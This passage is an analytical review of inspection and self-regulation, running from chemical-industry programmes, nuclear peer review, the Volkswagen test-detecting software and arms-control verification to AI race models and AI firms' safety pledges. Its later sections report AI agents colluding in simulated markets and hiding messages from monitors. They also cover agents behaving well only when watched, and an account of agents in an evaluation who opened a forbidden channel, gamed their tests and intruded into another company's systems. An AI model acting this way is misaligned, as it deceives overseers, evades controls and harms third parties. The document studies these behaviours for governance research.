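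The programme looks much better when measured by accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. This estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution pushed firms to join but did not itself make their plants safer, which is open to doubt. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

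Both findings could be true, because an explosion damages the firm's own plant and gets into the news, while a slow release of solvent mostly harms neighbours who may never hear of it. A programme that spreads good advice can help firms prevent losses they already wanted to avoid, but persuading them to spend money for other people's benefit is harder.

The firms did get some of what they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its own institution. King and Lenox point out that fishermen suffer directly if they take too many fish, whereas a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public thinks.

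King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. The association moved partway towards this in 2005, when it began requiring outside auditors to certify every member's management system. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal report that credited the pair's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

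Later studies give little sign that certification changed much. A preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Auditors certified that a firm had procedures for setting and pursuing goals, but the firm did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. The programme also had less left to add, because by 2002 the law already required 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues.

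### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 showed American nuclear operators how much they depended on one another. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). By the end of 1980, every utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

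Around 2010, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluated each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and the report. Some worked for INPO permanently, some were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. An executive whose site had earned a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The public never saw the grades, but the operators' mutual insurance company did and charged well-graded sites less. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

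*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, noted that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that authority, and INPO can tell it about a dangerous plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on duty. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987, a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO therefore needed about three years and the NRC's intervention to overcome one member's resistance.

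The utilities pay for INPO and their chief executives sit on its board, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). In Gujarat, factories also paid their auditors, and the auditors filed false reports. But a false report about one factory there did not threaten the others, whereas an accident at one utility could cause other utilities to lose their plants, so each chief executive would like INPO to be strict with the other 25. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists its independence from its board among the reasons it works.

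A speaker at CSIS, a Washington think tank, credited INPO and self-regulation with raising a typical nuclear plant's output from 63 per cent of its capacity in the 1980s to 91 per cent about thirty years after INPO's founding. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, more carefully compared 47 plants already running before the accident. They estimated the risk that a working reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly, allowing for factors such as how recently the plant had refuelled. Sudden shutdowns matter because they strain the equipment and can turn one fault into several. The average risk fell to 80 per cent of its pre-accident level in 1980–85 and to 51 per cent in 1986–91. The reduction was concentrated in plants that had started with high risks.

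It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The NRC had also tightened its requirements for training and control rooms, inspected plants more often and kept several closed for years, and David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the whole effort. Some of the worst plants would probably have improved anyway, because an unusually bad run tends to end. Changes in the electricity industry also help explain the rise in output. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that operating performance rose by about 10 per cent as states opened their electricity markets and a few large companies bought many of the plants.

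Safety also tends to be profitable in the nuclear power industry. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO's record is therefore better evidence that peers can help firms do something profitable than that they can stop a firm from taking a profitable risk.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO, the industry's own safety body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had found the damage. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let it delay shutting the plant down for an inspection. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28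 million.

King and Lenox think enforceable penalties may explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. That is plausible, but INPO also had far fewer members, and they ran broadly similar reactors. Regulation shielded them from competition, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Chemical companies make thousands of products and compete for the same customers.

INPO's success may now weaken the NRC oversight it partly depends on. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair justifies many of the agency's changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Lochbaum, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed an earlier proposal to let operators take over some of the NRC's engineering inspections, arguing that self-assessment could not replace them. If operators listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, a less active NRC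 gives them less reason to listen. New companies may also free ride on the reputation INPO's members have built. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although several others said they might.

### Cars that could recognise a test

FirstEnergy's employees misled a regulator about one reactor. Volkswagen, the German carmaker, built its deception into about 11 million diesel cars.

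American regulators tested new car models on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Running the controls fully all the time would have used more fuel or required more expensive equipment.

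Regulators could not have raised *p*, the probability of detection in deterrence theory, by running more laboratory tests, because Volkswagen had made its cars almost certain to pass each one.

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests came to light through research that wasn't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet American emissions limits on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California, taking one to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat's were 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The engineers published their results in May 2014, identifying the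 cars only by letter and accusing nobody of fraud.

Volkswagen then spent more than a year blaming technical faults, and recalled cars for a software update that did little good. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The company finally gave in to the threat of losing permission to sell cars, which regulators could carry out at once and without proving fraud in court.

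Volkswagen had not expected to pay much. In March 2016, defending itself against its shareholders, it pointed out that the largest fine in a comparable American case had been $100 million for about 1.1 million vehicles, or $91 each. It later agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, covering about 475,000 American cars, or about $31,000 each. It also pleaded guilty to crimes and paid $4.3 billion in penalties. The total cost worldwide passed €30 billion, the chief executive resigned, and two employees went to prison in the United States. A penalty this large can deter a firm only if the firm expects it, and earlier cases had given Volkswagen reason to expect a far smaller one.

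Regulators had also learned from those earlier cases what to look for. In 1998 seven makers of lorry engines settled similar accusations for about $1 billion, including $83 million in civil penalties. One of them, Cummins, agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over software in pickup trucks, without admitting wrongdoing. Changing the test was the more promising remedy, because software cannot limit emissions only during tests if it cannot tell a test from an ordinary drive. After the Volkswagen scandal, American regulators told carmakers to expect unpredictable tests, and the European Union began requiring tests on the road.

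### Agreements between hostile states

When a state breaks an agreement, its rival's main response is to break it too, since no regulator can threaten to withdraw a state's licence as it could a company's. That threat deters cheating only if the rival can discover the breach while it can still respond effectively. The table compares three agreements that relied on very different amounts of inspection.

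| | Biological Weapons Convention | INF Treaty | Nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden** | Making or stockpiling biological weapons | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Using nuclear material for weapons |
| **Inspections** | None | On site, from 1988 to 2001 | Of the material Iraq declared |
| **Main breach** | Soviet weapons programme | Russian cruise missile, which Russia denied | Secret enrichment of uranium |
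| **What exposed it** | Chiefly defectors | American intelligence | Inspections after Iraq lost a war |

**The Biological Weapons Convention** came into force in 1975. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1975 the Soviet Union was already expanding its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

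In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could investigate the outbreak only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

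Without inspections, an honest government could not show that it was honest. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme of its own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found none.

**The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty**, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, had some of the most intrusive inspections the superpowers had ever accepted. Each side inspected the other's bases, watched it destroy missiles and kept a permanent team at the gate of a missile factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets in Utah. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

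Votkinsk also made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The treaty therefore let the Americans measure what came out of the gate and scan the inside of large containers. They could then check, without searching the factory itself, that no banned missile was leaving. In 1990, however, it emerged that several of the Soviet Union's allies had undeclared missiles of a type the treaty covered.

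Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. American officials later said they thought Russia had exploited a rule that allowed longer-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. In their account, Russia tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one. This let it develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range without either test alone revealing the breach. Russia denied this and accused the United States of breaching the treaty. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Inspectors might not have found the missile even if they had stayed, since the treaty gave them access only to listed sites.

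**Iraq** had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in buildings on the site the inspectors were visiting. Late in 1990 the inspectors correctly accounted for all the declared material, but they learned nothing from this about the rest of the programme.

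After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to build a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

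In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires states to declare much more about their nuclear activities. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 states have brought it into force. But it binds only states that agree to it, and a state planning to cheat has good reason to refuse.

### Inspections that reveal too much

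An honest state may also have good reason to refuse inspectors. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that any monitoring that reveals enough to show that a state is complying will often also reveal enough to endanger its security.

As an invented example, suppose a state has ten bases, and its rival fears that one of them hides banned missiles. Inspectors who visit *n* of the bases at random have an *n*/10 chance of finding the missiles. The rival will disarm only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, so it needs six visits. But each visit also reveals that base's defences, and a rival that knew the defences of four bases could win with a surprise attack, so the state can allow at most three visits. Both sides keep arming, although both would be better off with a deal.

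Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the two world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They estimate that these three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors who could search anywhere for weapons would also learn where the country's leaders were and who guarded them. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and press reports the next month said that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have some. Other governments had taken his efforts to conceal this weakness as evidence that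 he had weapons.

The argument that inspections threaten a state's security is hard to test, because a state that intends to cheat will also make it. When the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it said inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets. Outsiders could not tell whether these objections were sincere.

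The trade-off is less severe for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a weapon looks like civilian technology and is closely tied to the rest of a state's economy or armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely at many things, most of which are legitimate secrets. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment. A missile is large and has no civilian use, so the teams at Votkinsk and in Utah could do much of their work from the factory gate. In the invented example, the host could allow all six visits if inspections revealed missiles but not defences.

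### What a few cases can prove

The Volkswagen case is enough to show that a firm can pass official emissions tests for years while breaking the limits on the road. But these cases don't show how often inspection succeeds, because governments may accept strict inspection mainly when they already intend to comply. Gorbachev, for example, wanted to end an expensive arms race, and that may have contributed as much to the INF Treaty's early success as the inspectors did.

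The record omits cheating that nobody discovered. It also omits many of the inspectors' successes, because a breach that they prevent or correct early rarely becomes a scandal that people write about. Routine inspection may therefore be more useful than it looks in these cases, where the cheating was mostly exposed in other ways.

The most informative comparison is within the Soviet Union. From 1988 to 1991, the Soviet government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while secretly running a biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty that provided for no inspectors. Because the same government was dealing with the same rival, a general difference in honesty cannot explain the difference in behaviour. The same was true of the Gujarat audit firms that worked under both arrangements. The inspections may explain it, but a laboratory was also much easier to hide than a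 missile, and the Soviet Union may have wanted to keep its biological weapons more than the missiles it destroyed.

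## Simulations of AI developers and experiments with AI agents

Competition to build the most capable AI has a much shorter history than the chemical industry or arms control, and nobody can rerun it under different rules, so researchers have built models of it. They have also begun to test whether monitoring and sanctions affect AI systems as they affect people.

### A race in which safety costs speed

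*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

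Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if µ is at least *en*. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase. It rises with µ, because skimping on precautions then does less to decide who wins.

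The table gives the probability of disaster, in per cent, that the model's formulas imply when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| **Five teams** | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Knowing each other's progress raises the risk here because the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and hardly any if the second team is close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With a µ of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

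This is not an argument against inspectors, because the model has no safety rule for them to check. The teams learn how capable their rivals are, not how safely they are behaving. Each team also chooses only once, so nobody can retaliate later. Motives matter a great deal in the model. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

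*To regulate or not* (2019) presents an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Unsafe development is again harder to avoid when there are more teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain a reckless team, which then wins the race.

### Rivals who share the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulates companies that choose how fast to develop AI while danger accumulates. Three companies start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 per cent.

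The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing companies would choose the assumed pace. The model itself produces the comparison with the common rule, which also depends on these inputs. If the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes companies choose the assumed pace.

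Each company in the model gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only part of the danger it adds. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, still far above 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

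If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the race would slow to the pace companies would set if they coordinated. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because telling a rival how far ahead you are is different from sharing the findings that gave you the lead. Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and may worry about foreign rivals.

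A large enough shared danger can restrain selfish companies without an enforcer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that both lose all future profits if a disaster occurs. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

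Developers also need to see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. Knowing whether a rival has stopped can therefore make restraint easier, even if knowing the rival's capability makes a race more dangerous.

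### Users who trust and users who check

Customers can also discipline a developer. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check*, modelled repeated dealings between developers and users. A developer either pays a cost *c* to make its product safe or sells an unsafe one and suffers a punishment *v*. Users follow one of five strategies:

- Some always adopt the product and never check it.
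- Some never adopt it.
- Tit-for-tat users check in every round and stop using the product if it proves unsafe.
- Trusting users play tit-for-tat until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally.
- Distrustful users play tit-for-tat until they have seen several unsafe rounds in a row, and then stay away and check only occasionally.

Users and developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 from a user who adopts its product throughout ten rounds, and making the product safe reduces this by 0.5. If all users adopt without checking, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 4 − *v*, so the safe developer earns more only if *v* is more than 0.5. Bashir and colleagues give this as their condition for a stable state in which everybody uses safe AI. It follows directly from the payoffs and is Becker's condition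 for deterrence, with *v* as the expected penalty.

The results about checking are more informative. A user who checks abandons an unsafe developer after one round, so the developer loses nine-tenths of its income from that user. Even with a punishment of only 0.1, the payoffs imply that safety is the developer's better choice if more than about 11 per cent of users check. But once products are safe, checking reduces a user's payoff, so each user gains by leaving it to others, which is again second-order free riding.

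The outcome then depends on the cost of checking. With the punishment at 0.1, all developers became safe when the cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, behavior cycled much as it does in the inspection game: users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, users eventually abandoned the technology and developers stayed unsafe. Safe development persisted at higher costs when simulated users learned by trial and error, because experimenting kept some of them checking.

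In a third possible outcome, everyone goes on adopting unsafe AI. This can happen if an unsafe product is still better for its users than no product and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety. Users have no reason to stop using it, so only a larger punishment can make this outcome unstable.

The model leaves out most of the difficulties of enforcement. Every unsafe product that users adopt incurs the punishment, and there is no inspector who might miss it, take a bribe or stop looking. Checks also always reveal the truth, so the model cannot represent a developer that builds a product to recognise the test, as Volkswagen did. Its findings concern self-interested developers, not adversarial ones.

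### People and AI systems in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They had 172 pairs choose between safe development, which moved a player forward one step per round, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the chance that the winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

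Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90 per cent, and not significantly less often than when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after both of their planned hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need a new test. If they hold up, assurance that a rival is also being careful may slow a losing company more than a penalty would.

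Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models and added races with up to five players. They first tested whether the models understood the game. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected earnings. Supplying the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change how a model played. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond very differently to their opponents.

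This makes it hard to interpret experiments that put AI models under human institutions. If a model stops cheating after researchers introduce a fine, the fine may have worked as an incentive, or the new wording may have changed the model's answer. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

In GovSim (2024), an early experiment of this kind, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share resources such as a fishery. Most of the models exhausted the resource, and communication helped, as it had in Ostrom's laboratory. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free riders in public goods games. They may have worked out that a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these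 results may not describe current ones.

### Sanctions for software

Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which plan and act with little human help. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training each agent to behave well is not enough. In simulated markets, agents pursuing only the goals their owners had set have divided up commodities among themselves or reduced competition without being told to, behavior that testing any one agent alone would not reveal.

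They propose building an institution around the agents. A "governance graph" sets out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and rewards and sanctions are meant to make following the rules each agent's best choice. This is mechanism design applied to software agents. In a companion paper, they apply this approach to collusion in a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

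Sanctions deter agents, like human offenders, only if they are caught often enough. Agents can make detection less likely by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text or prices, which Pierucci and colleagues list as a danger. Agents that interact repeatedly may not need messages, since they can settle into high prices by responding to each other. The monitor then has to infer collusion from the prices, and risks punishing agents that are competing honestly.

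The researchers also cite evidence that models can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. They treat this as a reason to rely less on training, but it is also a problem for monitors, because an agent that can tell when it is being watched may obey the rules only then.

### Agents that attacked their own test

AI agents in a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked together to break the rules of their evaluation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts the incident from reports by OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were in internal cybersecurity tests that were meant to keep them isolated from one another. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to share discoveries and divide up tasks. They organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700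 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

These agents were adversarial by the definition used for people and firms, because they worked to defeat the test. The number of agents that did this also matters. The backup service that Aiyer and colleagues designed could tolerate arbitrary behavior, including collusion, from fewer than a third of its members, or at most 399 in a group of 1,200. The tests were a different kind of system, but any safeguard that depends on participants acting alone is at risk when more than half of them act together.

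The incident shows that putting agents under evaluation is not enough to make them behave as the evaluator intends. But one incident cannot show how often agents would do the same, or whether sanctions would have stopped them. OpenAI was relying on isolation, which is a barrier rather than an incentive.

### Why the operator has to answer

Törnberg argues that some familiar sanctions may not work on agents at all. Human institutions rely on people keeping the same identity, so that a cheat keeps his bad reputation. But an agent can be copied, replaced or run under a new name. A water thief who moves to a new village at least has to leave his land, while an operator can delete a misbehaving agent and immediately start an identical one. Even if the threat of deletion changes how the agent behaves, the operator loses almost nothing when the agent is deleted.

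He concludes that the people or organisations that operate the agents must be held accountable, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it used. Operators can be fined, and they cannot escape a fine by copying or deleting their agents. The usual problems with fines remain, since an operator may have too little money to pay or may falsify the records.

This is part of a set of seven principles that Törnberg draws from research on human institutions. People who operate agents should contribute to the shared services they use, and anyone with authority over others should be open to challenge. Institutions should separate conflicting functions, keep judgments independent, reward the correction of errors, leave the choice of goals to people, and revise any of their own rules that fail.

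The principle about independence matters to the question of who guards the guardians, because agents that look separate may share the same underlying model and make the same mistakes. If all three guards in Hurwicz's circle are copies of one model, a flaw that leads one to overlook a theft will probably lead the other two to overlook it as well. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.

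He proposes experiments to test whether the principles work on AI agents, and does not claim that they will. Because agents can be copied, researchers could place matched groups of them under different rules, which is impossible with villages. He also designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents whose operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other papers. So far the journal illustrates the principles but does not provide evidence for them.

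## The record of AI developers' voluntary promises

Anyone who wants to hold AI companies responsible for their agents needs to know how those companies behave when nobody can enforce their promises. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made many safety promises they could break without penalty. In most cases, their only reasons to keep them were their own convictions, their reputations and their rivals' behaviour.

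### Scoring the promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked them against evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

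On average, companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Companies tended to do best on promises that required little sacrifice. All reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. They averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models of that kind and passed automatically. They averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 had published no evidence of keeping any part of that promise.

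Self-interested companies would produce much the same pattern. But the low score for security also has an innocent explanation. Describing defences in detail helps thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues measured what companies could show in public, which may differ from what the companies did. They also could not tell whether the promises had changed the companies' conduct.

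The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged about 40 per cent. The members include the best-known developers, which have the most reputation to lose, as did the chemical firms that joined Responsible Care. The Forum's members also have more staff to write up what they do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for testing their models against "red lines" of severe risk. When the policies were due, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had broken at least part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 20 signatories and 12 published policies.

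A company can also keep such a promise by publishing a policy that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A policy that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so most companies could have promised much more by copying their peers. Even that policy would have fallen well short of the standard in those older industries.

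Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores cover only written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But vague promises are harder to enforce through reputation, because critics can hardly prove that a company failed to do what was "appropriate". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a remedy from finance, in which a company or a firm it hires turns each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can then check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on compliance were still limited, and no standard audit existed.

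The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C− on preparing for threats to humanity's survival.

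The index grades companies against the experts' standards rather than the companies' own promises, so a low grade does not mean a company broke a promise. The institute is also hardly neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said at the time that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed out on marks for things they do but have not published.

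It also found, without relying on grading, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. All four had also banned military uses of their models and later reversed those bans.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

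Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so a promise with this condition does not bind companies when they are most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all lower their standards together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

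*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that people had misread the original promise. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of deceit, but it also means that the promise was never much of a constraint, since Anthropic could withdraw it just when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

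In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the policy change as Anthropic giving up on hard commitments. He thinks the company will now release a model whenever it convinces itself that the benefits are large enough. But he credits the earlier versions of the policy with strengthening Anthropic's safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies.

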